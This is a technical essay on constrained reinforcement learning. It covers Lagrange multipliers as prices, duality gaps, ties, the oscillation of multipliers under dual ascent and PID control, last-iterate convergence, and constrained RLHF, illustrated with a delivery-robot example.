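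A price may also increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks. Parents sometimes collected their children late, which kept a teacher at work. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about three dollars) for parents more than ten minutes late, when the monthly fee was about 1,400 shekels. Late arrivals rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice their earlier level, with no comparable rise at the other four centres. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but lateness stayed high.

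A common explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had not known how the centre would respond to lateness, and learned from the fine that the consequences were mild. If trained agents reacted either way, penalising unsafe behaviour could increase it.

For an agent that maximises r − λc exactly, this cannot happen. Suppose policy 1 is optimal at λ₁ and policy 2 is optimal at a higher price λ₂, with rewards R₁ and R₂ and costs C₁ and C₂. Then:

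R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂ and R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁

Adding these and rearranging gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₂ is no larger than C₁, which means a higher price never raises the cost. The parents broke this pattern because the fine also changed their sense of obligation or their beliefs about the centre. A robot that starts training from random behaviour has no sense of obligation to lose, and the training program changes its policy without having to persuade it.

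Real training only approximates the maximum, so the result only indicates what training tends to do. A language model is also a less certain case than the robot, because it learns from human writing before any constrained training begins and may have acquired habits of refusal that work somewhat like the parents' norms. The day-care study is a reason to test for such an effect in language models, but weak evidence that one exists.

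### The trade-off in every finite multiplier

Defenders of the price view can reply that choosing a limit still involves a trade-off. While λ is 6, training favours any behaviour that adds more than 6 units of reward per unit of cost, whatever the designer intended. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that each policy update in the Lagrangian method is the same as one with a fixed penalty equal to the current λ. The two methods differ only in how λ changes between updates. Even CPO, which keeps no multiplier from one update to the next, implied a price at every step of the robot example.

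Someone also has to choose the budget. Ray and colleagues call it a hyperparameter that a human selects, and they used the same limit of 25 for very different robots and tasks. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) finds that a stricter safety threshold leads to fewer failures but slower progress on the task. A designer who uses such results to pick a threshold is choosing how much performance to give up for safety. If the robot's designer learns that λ* is 6 and keeps the budget at 0.25, the decision makes sense only if another unit of near misses would do harm equal to at least 6 units of reward.

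A penalty can also serve as a prohibition. *ROSARL* derives a penalty for unsafe states and proves that training with it minimises the probability of reaching them. The method needs no safety budget, but it also cannot use one, because it aims for the fewest violations rather than an acceptable number.

The reply is right about the agent, which responds to λ the same way however the designer arrived at it, but it is less convincing about the designer. When the new contract doubled the robot's rewards, λ* at a budget of 0.25 rose from 6 to 12. If the designer believed that a near miss does 6 in harm, they should then loosen the budget to 0.5, because the medium route would now be worth its near misses. But a designer who set the budget because pedestrians will tolerate at most one near miss in four trips should keep it at 0.25 and accept the higher λ*.

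## Whether any fixed price produces the required behaviour

A designer with a fixed budget would like to find one value of λ for which training the agent on r − λc produces the behaviour the budget requires. This can fail for the delivery robot. With a budget of 0.25, the robot should split its trips evenly between the slow and medium routes, but those routes score equally at λ* = 6, so an agent trained at that price may always take just one of them. The same four researchers worked out both a strong general argument for prices and a strict limit on them.

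### Why the duality gap is zero

Lagrangian methods work best on convex problems, where averaging two candidate solutions gives a third whose reward is at least the average of theirs and whose cost is at most the average. Reinforcement learning lacks this property if we average policies. Suppose a robot has to cross a river to reach a depot, turning left after the north bridge or right after the south bridge. Policy A takes the north bridge and would turn left after either bridge. Policy B takes the south bridge and would turn right after either. Both reach the depot every time and earn 10. If we average their probabilities state by state, the robot picks a bridge by coin toss and then a turn by a second toss, so it goes the wrong way half the time and earns only 5 on average.

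Averaging works if we apply it to occupation measures instead. Only policy A ever visits the far end of the north bridge, so in the averaged measure every visit there ends in a left turn. To turn a measure ρ back into a policy, we divide:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / ρ(s)

Here ρ(s, a) is the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a, and ρ(s) is its total share of time in s. The resulting robot tosses a coin at the river, then turns the right way and earns 10. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that this conversion always reproduces the averaged measure when there are finitely many states and actions.

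Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, use the same idea for agents with continuous states and actions. With V(d) as the best reward at budget d, their proof runs as follows:

1. Take two budgets and the best policy for each.
2. Average the two occupation measures. Reward and cost are weighted sums of the measure, so the new policy's reward is exactly halfway between the two rewards, and its cost is at most halfway between the two budgets.
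3. The best reward at the halfway budget is therefore at least the average of the other two. The same holds for any other proportions, so V is concave.

V is concave, so the line of slope λ* that touches the frontier at the chosen budget d lies on or above the whole frontier. No policy lies above this line, so the bound g(λ*) equals V(d) and the duality gap is zero.

The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, at least one policy that stays strictly under the limit, and a policy class that includes every way of assigning probabilities to actions. Paternain and colleagues conclude that, under these conditions, budgets and fixed weights trace out the same frontier. They add that a budget and its weight are not simply related, and that the budget is often much easier to specify than the weight.

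### What remains approximate with neural networks

A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Suppose that for any policy, some setting of the network matches its action probabilities in every state to within a total difference of ε. Paternain and colleagues show that the value of the dual problem then falls short of the true optimum by at most:

(B_r + λ_ε B_c) · ε / (1 − γ)

B_r and B_c are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. The multiplier appears in the bound because an imprecise policy may exceed the budget, and each unit of tightening to allow for this lowers the reward by about λ. If ε is 0.01, γ is 0.99, B_r and B_c are both 1 and the multiplier is 6, the shortfall is at most 7, while the total reward could be as high as 100.

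One test of the theory used a grid where the agent must cross one of two bridges. The shorter path uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent has to avoid with 99% probability. Computing the best path exactly for each multiplier effectively eliminated the duality gap. With one approximate policy update per multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. Policies that had to treat groups of squares alike left larger gaps, and with very coarse groupings the agent could not learn the task.

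Paternain and colleagues concede that most policies in the literature don't meet the condition on the network. The network usually outputs only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network can't represent a robot that drives at either 2 or 10 kilometres an hour with equal probability, because a single bell curve with the same mean would put most of its probability between those speeds. This matters for prices because the best constrained policy is often such a mixture.

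### The monitoring problem

Two years later, the same researchers described a problem whose optimal multipliers are easy to find but useless for training, in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). The agent moves between three states, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It earns 1 for each step in R0, but must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2.

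The best acceptable policy is to toss a fair coin at every step, which puts the agent in each state a third of the time. No acceptable policy can spend longer in R0, because R1 and R2 must take up the other two thirds.

These constraints are minimums, so the multipliers act as bonuses instead of penalties. The agent earns λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. Its best behaviour depends on the bonuses as follows, and the cases with the two regions swapped are the same:

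| Bonuses | Best behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R0 every second step | R1 and R2 share half the time, so at least one falls short |
| λ₁ = 1, λ₂ below 1 | Avoid R2 | No time in R2 |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R1 | No time in R0 or R2 |
| λ₁ = λ₂, both above 1 | Stay in R1 or in R2 | No time in R0 |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything | Anything |

In the fourth case, an agent that chose its region by coin toss at the start of each run would meet both minimums on average over many runs. But in each run it would neglect one region completely, and it would earn nothing from R0.

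With multipliers of (1, 1), the agent earns 1 at every step wherever it is, so all policies tie. The coin-tossing policy is one of them, but as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, this is a tautology and doesn't help find that policy. The optimal multipliers also don't depend on the exact requirement. They would still be (1, 1) if the minimums were 40% for R1 and 20% for R2, although the agent would have to divide its time differently.

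Let Π* be the set of policies that solve the constrained problem, and Π(λ*) the set that maximise the Lagrangian at the prices λ*. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that Π(λ*) contains Π*, which also follows from the inequalities behind complementary slackness.

A policy in Π(λ*) need not be in Π*, as the tie in the delivery robot example shows, because the Lagrangian charges for overspending and credits unused budget at the same rate. A fixed price is sure to produce the required behaviour only if every policy in Π(λ*) is also in Π*.

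### Why ties are common

At a fixed λ the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and any such process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal deterministic policy. But a CMDP often has no deterministic solution, and then Π(λ*) contains both the randomised solution and at least one deterministic policy that doesn't solve the problem. For this reason, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls it "seriously flawed" to find λ* and then simply maximise the combined reward.

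The post compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob plays each move a third of the time, she breaks even on average whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and beat her. Only an even mixture of moves leaves him nothing to gain by changing. A solution to a CMDP must likewise be a best response to λ* and leave no reason to change λ*. Dual ascent raises the price if the robot always takes the medium route, because the robot then exceeds its budget, and lowers the price if it always takes the slow route.

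A two-state example in the post shows that the optimal price does not determine how often the agent should take a costly action. The agent starts on the left or on the right, and only one step counts. From the left, it can stay put for zero reward and zero cost, or move right for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Starting on the right gives a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, and the expected cost must not exceed zero. If three quarters of starts are on the left, the agent should move right from there a third of the time. If nine tenths are, it should move a ninth of the time. The optimal multiplier is 1 in both cases, and at that price moving and staying score the same. In an unconstrained problem, by contrast, the best action in a state never depends on how often the agent starts there.

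The post presents CMDPs as a test of Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. One way to write a constrained goal as a single reward is to combine reward and cost at a fixed price. This fails when the solution has to randomise, at least if the agent's states and actions are unchanged.

This may matter little in practice. With one constraint, some solution randomises in at most one state, as in Rawat's factory, which had 18 states. If the agent seldom reaches that state, always choosing one of the two tied actions makes little difference. The monitoring problem has only three states, and the agent visits all of them constantly, so each choice matters a great deal.

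Fixed prices also work well when the frontier is smoothly curved. Suppose a robot can drive at any speed v from 0 to 4, with a reward of 8v − v² and a cost of v. At λ = 6 its score is 2v − v², which is highest at v = 1. At λ = 4 the best speed is 2. Each extra unit of speed adds less reward than the one before, so each price has a single best speed, and λ = 6 produces the speed that exactly meets a cost budget of 1.

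The tie between the slow and medium routes is a problem for a designer who wants the limit itself to hold. If a near miss really does 6 units of harm, the two routes are equally good once that harm is subtracted, so a designer who thinks of λ as a Pigouvian tax has no reason to mind which one the robot takes.

### When the agent may not randomise

Some designers rule out randomised policies. According to the post, choosing at random what each visitor to a website sees makes it hard to explain decisions or hold anyone accountable for them. But the best deterministic policy can be much worse than the best randomised one, and even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

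Fixed prices also fail more completely when the delivery robot must always take the same route. Suppose it gains a fourth route through quiet streets, with a reward of 7 and a cost of 0.2. If the budget is 0.25, the quiet route is the best it can do. That route scores at least as well as the slow route only if λ is 5 or less, and at least as well as the medium route only if λ is about 6.7 or more. No λ satisfies both conditions, so no fixed price makes the quiet route optimal, even in a tie.

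Ramirez and colleagues base their case against fixed penalties on a smooth version of this problem. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise a loss of cos x while keeping a cost of sin x at or below a limit. Raising x lowers the loss but increases the cost, so the best x is the one at which the cost equals the limit. If the limit is 0.6, the best x is about 0.64 and the loss is 0.8.

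With a fixed penalty weight w, training instead minimises cos x + w sin x. This function is concave, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. Training gives x = π/2 (loss 0, cost 1) for any weight below 1 and x = 0 (loss 1, cost 0) for any weight above 1, and the two ends tie at a weight of exactly 1. The usual calculus condition for a constrained optimum gives a multiplier of 0.75, but at that weight the required x has the highest penalised loss in the range.

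This doesn't contradict the duality theorem, which assumes that the agent can randomise. Suppose we choose x at random, taking π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The expected cost is then exactly 0.6, and the expected loss is 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the best single x. The dual problem's best bound on the loss is also 0.4, at a weight of 1, so randomising closes the duality gap.

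The example is therefore most relevant to deterministic systems, such as a classifier that a company trains once and deploys. In such systems, a fixed weight can reach only the points of the trade-off curve that lie on the curve's convex envelope, the shape a string would take if stretched tightly around the curve. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a designer would need to know the curve around the limit to check whether the required point lies on the envelope, and so would already have solved the constrained problem.

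Letting the multiplier move while damping its changes recovered the required x at every limit tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. The damped update is equivalent to adding a penalty on the square of the violation, which is (ρ/2)(sin x − 0.6)² for a limit of 0.6. With the multiplier at 0.75 and ρ above about 2, the required x becomes a local minimum. But the penalty for one more unit of cost now depends on how far sin x is from the limit, so it is no longer a fixed price.

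Randomness in the environment can sometimes replace randomness in the policy. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) study continuous problems in which no single state has a positive probability, as is typical of noisy physical systems. In these problems, deterministic policies can achieve every combination of reward and cost that randomised ones can, and the duality gap is again zero. For example, a robot could take the slow route whenever the tenth decimal of its starting position is even, which would produce an even mixture of routes from a deterministic policy. However, Rozada and colleagues warn that knowing λ* may not be enough to recover the right policy.

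### Averaging and regularisation

One remedy is to choose at random among the policies from a training run. Chen and colleagues showed that dual ascent produces policies whose mixture is close to optimal even when none of them is optimal alone. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object on practical grounds that the designer has to store every policy and that the limit holds only on average over the random draw. If a company drew one policy from the delivery robot's mixture for each of 1,000 robots, about 500 of them would always take the medium route and have twice the permitted number of near misses.

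The designer also can't easily compress the mixture into one network. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the average is over policies, not over the parameters that describe them. Averaging two networks' weights generally gives a network that behaves like neither. Averaging their action probabilities state by state has the same flaw that sent the robot the wrong way after the bridge. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid averaging by continuing to update the multipliers while the agent operates.

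The other main remedy changes the objective so that each price has only one best response. A common change is to add τ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. In the three-route example, the robot picks each route with probability proportional to exp(score/τ). With τ = 0.5 and λ = 6.05, it takes the slow route on 51% of trips, the medium route on 48% and the fast route on 1%. Its average cost is 0.25, as required, and its average reward is 7.48, compared with the optimal 7.5.

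The size of the bonus involves a compromise:

| | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.05 | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price that meets the budget | 6.05 | 6.00 | None reliably |
| Reward at that price | 7.48 | 7.50 | Depends on the tie |
| Cost if the price is 0.1 lower | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The last row of the "no bonus" column is based on a starting price of 6. A larger bonus makes the behaviour less sensitive to errors in the price but moves it further from the true optimum. Lu and colleagues find the same pattern in general, with a loss of reward that includes a term proportional to τ and an effect of multiplier errors that grows as τ shrinks. Their algorithm uses this trade-off to recover one usable policy at the end, by fixing the final multiplier and solving the problem with the entropy bonus.

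Related methods also regularise the multiplier. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) adds a term in λ² alongside the entropy term, and *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves convergence for a regularised scheme with any number of constraints. Rozada and colleagues replace the entropy term with a penalty on the squared size of each action, for agents that should not randomise.

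In the monitoring problem, an entropy bonus of any size solves the original task exactly. With both multipliers at 1, all policies earn the same, and tossing a fair coin in every state has the highest entropy, so the bonus selects the required policy. This works partly because the two minimums happen to be equal. With minimums of 40% and 20%, the multipliers would have to differ from 1 to make the agent favour R1.

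### What a correct price certifies

Even without these remedies, a designer can use the upper bound g(λ) to check how close a policy is to the best one allowed. At λ = 6.05 the slow route has the highest score, 6, and adding 0.25λ gives a bound of 7.51. The robot with the entropy bonus gets 7.48 within the same budget, so no permitted policy can beat it by more than about 0.03. A rougher price of λ = 5 gives a bound of 7.75, which still shows that the robot's reward is within 0.27 of the best permitted.

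The bound is valid only if the designer knows the highest score at that price. A training run that ends before reaching this maximum will underestimate g(λ), and the supposed bound could then be lower than what some permitted policy earns. In small problems the designer can compute the maximum exactly, but with a large network they can usually only estimate it.

In the monitoring problem, setting both multipliers to 1 gives a bound of 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so no acceptable policy spends more than a third of its time in R0. An agent trained with those multipliers and no entropy bonus could still spend all its time in R1.

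## Why multipliers oscillate and whether they settle

No fixed price λ is guaranteed to keep the delivery robot within its budget of 0.25, so λ must keep changing. In the earlier trace of dual ascent with a step size of 1, λ climbed to 6 in eighteen rounds and then stayed within 0.25 of that value, while the robot alternated between the slow and medium routes.

This robot changes route as soon as the price changes. A neural network changes its behaviour over many updates, so its policy reflects earlier prices, and λ keeps rising even after it is high enough to make the policy eventually meet the constraint.

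### Overshoot from a late response

Suppose the robot picks the best route for the price from four rounds earlier. λ still passes 2 after three rounds, but the robot takes the fast route for four more, so λ reaches 5.25 before the robot switches to the medium route. λ reaches 6 three rounds later, but the robot takes another four rounds to switch to the slow route, so λ peaks at 7. Nine rounds on the slow route then lower λ to 4.75. Nine rounds on the medium route raise it back to 7, and the cycle repeats.

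| | Responds at once | Responds four rounds late |
|---|---|---|
| First peak of λ | 6 | 7 |
| Later range of λ | 5.75 to 6 | 4.75 to 7 |
| Later routes | One medium, one slow | Nine medium, nine slow |
| Long-run average cost | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Reducing the step size to 0.1 narrows the swings in λ to between 5.875 and 6.1, but the routes still come in runs of nine. The robot also exceeds the cost limit in each of the first 182 rounds instead of the first 14, and its total excess cost before the first slow trip rises from 7 to 61.

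### Dual ascent as integral control

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces the oscillation to a familiar fault of integral control. A controller adjusts an input, such as a heater's power, to hold a measurement at a target. An integral controller bases that input on the running total of past errors. Dual ascent is integral control of the agent's cost because λ, while it stays above zero, equals the step size times the running total of past differences between the cost and its limit.

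The running total grows until the error reaches zero, so it is largest when no further correction is needed. λ therefore peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Stooke and colleagues found this lag in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot. The late-responding delivery robot shows the same lag, since λ reaches 7 at the end of the nine medium rounds.

Their remedy adds two terms to the running total I:

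I ← max(0, I + cost − d)

λ = max(0, K_P(cost − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, cost − previous cost))

The proportional term, with weight K_P, responds to the current violation. The derivative term, with weight K_D, responds to increases in cost, even while the agent is under its limit, but not to decreases. Combining these with the integral term, with weight K_I, gives PID control. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives dual ascent with step size K_I.

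Suppose the robot splits its trips between the slow and medium routes. Each round, it cuts the medium route's share by 2 percentage points for every unit by which λ exceeds 6, and raises the share at the same rate when λ is below 6. It starts with 70% medium trips and a λ of 6. Under dual ascent with a step of 1, the share swings between about 30% and 70%, and λ between about 5 and 7. Each cycle takes about 63 rounds, and the swings never die down. Adding a proportional term with a K_P of 4 makes each swing only about half as large as the one before.

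Stooke and colleagues explain the damping with an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988. Under dual ascent, the policy's parameters behave like a weight on a spring, with the constraint violation as the pull and the curvature of the reward and cost as the friction. The robot's reward and cost are linear in its route mixture, so there is no friction. The proportional term can add friction but never removes any.

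The experiments used Safety Gym. When the four-legged robot had to press buttons, costs oscillated under dual ascent, and adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. A large enough step size also stopped the oscillation in costs, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes, and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term prevented the initial overshoot. These 2020 results improved on the benchmarks that Ray and colleagues published in 2019, and PID control is now a common baseline.

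### Estimating the disturbance

PID gains that suit one task may not suit another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which depends less on tuning. It treats every influence on the cost other than λ, including noise and drift in the policy, as a single disturbance. An estimator infers the disturbance from recent costs, and the controller adjusts λ to cancel it.

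The controller also changes the target. Instead of aiming for the budget from the start, it aims for a reference r(t) that begins at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d. If the cost starts out steady at x, the reference is:

r(t) = d + (x − d)(1 + kt)e^(−kt)

k sets how fast the target tightens. With a starting cost of 65 and a limit of 25, the target is about 54 when kt is 1 and about 33 when kt is 3. The agent can therefore exceed the limit early in training without raising λ as much as it would under dual ascent. If the target stays at d, the rule reduces to PID control.

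The abstract reports reductions of up to 74% in how often agents broke the limit, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. The gains vary a lot between learning algorithms. This table gives the share of training in which the agent was over its limit on two simulated tasks:

| Task and algorithm | Dual ascent | PID | Disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
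| CarPush, TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| RacecarGoal, DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

Even the best agent in the table exceeded its limit for 29% of training. On RacecarGoal, the improvement for DDPG and TD3 is smaller than the variation between runs. Much of the benefit seems to come from the moving target. In a test with PPO on RacecarGoal, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, compared with 79% for PID. Zhang and colleagues also prove a stability result, but for a simplified model in which the policy's changes are an outside disturbance rather than the result of learning.

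### Average policies and last policies

Over a full cycle, the gradually adjusting robot takes the medium route on half its trips, so its average cost is exactly 0.25. Standard theorems about primal-dual methods guarantee only this kind of average, but a company usually deploys the last policy. If training stops when the robot's use of the medium route peaks, that policy takes the medium route on 70% of trips and has an average cost of 0.35, 40% over the budget.

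Last-iterate convergence is a guarantee about the last policy, and plain primal-dual updates can fail to provide it even in very simple problems. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two players. One chooses x to maximise σxy and the other chooses y to minimise it, where σ is a positive constant. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size α at the same time, each step multiplies the distance between (x, y) and the solution by √(1 + α²σ²). This factor is above 1, so (x, y) spirals outwards.

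The gradually adjusting robot is an instance of this example, with its route share and λ as the two players. Its swings stay the same size because λ responds to the newest cost. If λ responded to the cost from one round earlier, each cycle would be about 37% wider than the last, until the robot was taking only one route at a time.

### Methods that make the last policy settle

*Regularisation* adds the missing friction directly. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* combines an entropy bonus for the policy with a term in λ² that makes the price decay slightly each round:

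λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(cost − d))

The decay also leaves the cost above its limit d. Once λ has settled, the decay of ητλ per round must balance the rise of η(cost − d), so the cost exceeds d by τλ, or 0.06 when λ = 6 and τ = 0.01. The designer can offset this by training to a slightly stricter limit, and the paper proves that a suitable margin eliminates the violation.

The same paper's *optimistic* method keeps the objective unchanged and uses a forecast. Each round, it takes a trial step in both the price and the policy, based on the previous round's measurements. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using measurements from the trial point. The price applied to the policy is therefore the running total of violations plus the latest violation counted a second time. Ignoring the bounds on λ, this is the PID rule with K_P equal to K_I and no derivative term, so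 control engineers and optimisation theorists developed nearly the same correction using different methods.

In a small experiment with equal step sizes, the last policy trained with plain updates violated its constraint. Both new methods met the constraint, and the optimistic one earned the most reward. PID control barely oscillated but earned far less reward.

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty on the square of the violation. For a cost limit, the charge per unit of cost becomes λ + β(J_c − d), with a floor of zero, where β is a positive constant. Multiplier networks use this form state by state. At λ = 6 and β = 4, a robot that always takes the medium route is charged 7 per unit, which makes the slow route better, while a robot that always takes the slow route is charged 5, which makes the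 medium route better. Only an even mixture of the two routes is stable, so the penalty breaks the tie that a constant price of 6 leaves between them.

The guarantees differ in how much work they require. For a last policy within ε of the optimum on both reward and constraint, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Method | Policy updates | Updates for ten times the accuracy | Conditions |
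|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised, 2023 | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 times as many | Every action keeps a minimum probability; one constraint |
| Augmented Lagrangian, 2026 | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 times as many | Training can start in any state |
| Regularised, 2026 | 1/ε^3.5 | About 3,000 times as many | A good starting policy |

The two regularised methods also require that some policy stays strictly inside the limit. The optimistic method is much faster in theory, because its error shrinks by a constant factor each round. But its proof requires that training can start in any state and that all optimal policies visit any given state with the same frequency. Lu and colleagues also object that its rate depends on constants with no known upper bound.

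The 2026 regularised method comes from Lu and colleagues' work on the entropy bonus. It moves the price so slowly that the best policy for the new price is always close to the best one for the old. A single policy update per round, starting from the current policy, is then enough to stay near the best policy. With K policy updates per round, the exponent falls to 2 + 3/2^K, which is 2.75 for two updates and about 2.4 for three. In a test with an agent that makes one choice between two options, much like the robot's choice between slow and medium, plain updates oscillated while the regularised method settled on the optimum.

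These theorems have little bearing on neural networks, because they mostly cover problems small enough for a table or policies that are simple functions of fixed features. In the second case, the features must represent the right policies almost perfectly. Lu and colleagues list the error each method can tolerate: order ε⁴ for their own, ε⁸ for the 2023 regularised method and ε¹⁶ for the augmented Lagrangian. With ε = 0.1, these are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. On larger robot-control tasks with neural networks, the augmented Lagrangian method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian, which has no such guarantee.

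### Language models

Li and colleagues apply the optimistic method to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of replies and a model fitted to their choices supplies the reward. The constrained version maximises helpfulness while keeping an average safety score above a threshold. It also penalises the language model for moving away from a reference model, its state before this stage of training.

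For any fixed λ, this penalty prevents ties, as an entropy bonus does, and leaves exactly one best policy. That policy gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(S/β), where S is the reply's combined score at that λ and β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty also adds curvature, which damps the oscillation, so the spiralling two-player example probably exaggerates how unstable such training is. Li and colleagues point out that plain updates still come with no guarantee for the last policy, which is the one that users get.

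The optimistic method's last policy provably converges to the optimum if training can choose any distribution over replies. The proof assumes bounded rewards, the existence of a policy strictly inside every limit, and a reference model that gives every possible reply at least some minimum probability. Language models technically meet the last condition, but the probability of any particular long reply is extremely small, so a bound that depends on it could be very loose. For a real network, the theorem guarantees only that the last policy ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent.

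### A comparison on eight tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough practical test in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight simulated tasks, four in which a simple robot moves around hazards and four in which a legged robot runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. For each task they trained agents at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and plotted the resulting rewards and costs as an estimated frontier. They then compared the best fixed multiplier with dual ascent and PID control at two cost limits per task. With ten random seeds per setting, this took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

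The estimated frontiers vary in shape. For a robot that must move in circles, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat. For a button-pressing robot, it is almost straight. For a hopping robot, it is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A true frontier can't steepen again, because mixing policies makes it concave. In that region the trained agents must have fallen short of what was possible, unless smoothing distorted the curve.

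No update rule was best throughout. There were sixteen combinations of task and limit, and the ten-seed averages for each rule came out as follows:

| | Fixed multiplier | Dual ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named best among those within the limit | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Average cost over the limit | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In the remaining combination, a goal-reaching task with a limit of 25, all three rules went over. Some misses were trivial, such as dual ascent's 25.35 under a limit of 25. Others were large:

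- On the goal-reaching task with a limit of 10, PID control averaged a cost of 27.47. The standard deviation across seeds was only 2.13, so this was not one unlucky run.
- On a four-legged running task with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier averaged 506.
- On the circling task with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier averaged 4.75, leaving most of the budget unused.

PID may have performed poorly partly because of its tuning. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. With these gains, a cost 17 above the limit adds less than 0.002 to the integral term of λ per update. Stooke and colleagues mostly used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, although the two papers may scale costs differently.

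Individual runs can also exceed the limit even when the average is within it. On the four-legged task, dual ascent averaged 323, below the limit of 400, but with a standard deviation of 163. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train to a stricter limit than the one they need.

### What λ measures after gradient scaling

Training updates the policy using gradients, which give the direction and steepness of the fastest increase in reward or cost. In every run of this study, Spoor and colleagues multiplied the cost gradient by a factor β, the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. This rescaling changes the meaning of λ, because at λ = 1 reward and cost now affect the policy update equally strongly, whatever their units.

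Stooke and colleagues introduced this scaling correction to make tuning easier. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies λ* by ten, so a controller tuned for the old rewards would respond too slowly. They trained agents with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, and the three learning curves were nearly identical with the correction.

With this scaling, the agent gives up λβ of reward to avoid each unit of cost, so λ is no longer in units of reward. When the robot moves all its trips from the slow route to the medium one, reward rises by 3 and cost by 0.5, so β is 3/0.5 = 6. The training log therefore shows a true price of 6 as λ = 1. If a new contract doubles the rewards, the true price rises to 12, but β also doubles, so the logged λ stays at 1.

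The same happens at any smooth optimum where the limit binds. The reward and cost gradients must cancel there, so with exact gradients the scaled λ must be 1, whatever the shadow price. Real gradient estimates are noisy, and the best multipliers in Spoor and colleagues' sweep differed between tasks, but neither those values nor the differences between them are shadow prices. Multiplying λ by β, which changes during training, gives the shadow price, as does the slope of the frontier. On the goal-reaching task, the fixed-multiplier agents earned a reward of 5.80 at a cost of 8.49 and 23.80 at a cost of 25.48, a slope of about 1.06 units of reward per unit of cost between those two points.

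### A moving price as a tax, a payment or a limit

A near miss does a pedestrian the same harm at every stage of training, so a swing in λ between 5 and 7 gives no information about the right Pigouvian tax. Averaging λ over whole cycles gives a better estimate of the shadow price than the latest value does, but even a settled price can be wrong, as in Rawat's factory, where it was about 17% too high. A proportional term also fits the tax view poorly, because it raises the penalty per near miss whenever the total is over budget. That matches the harm only if each near miss does more harm when near misses are more frequent. Regulators who follow Baumol and Oates by raising a tax until the air is clean enough could overshoot in the same way if factories take years to install new equipment.

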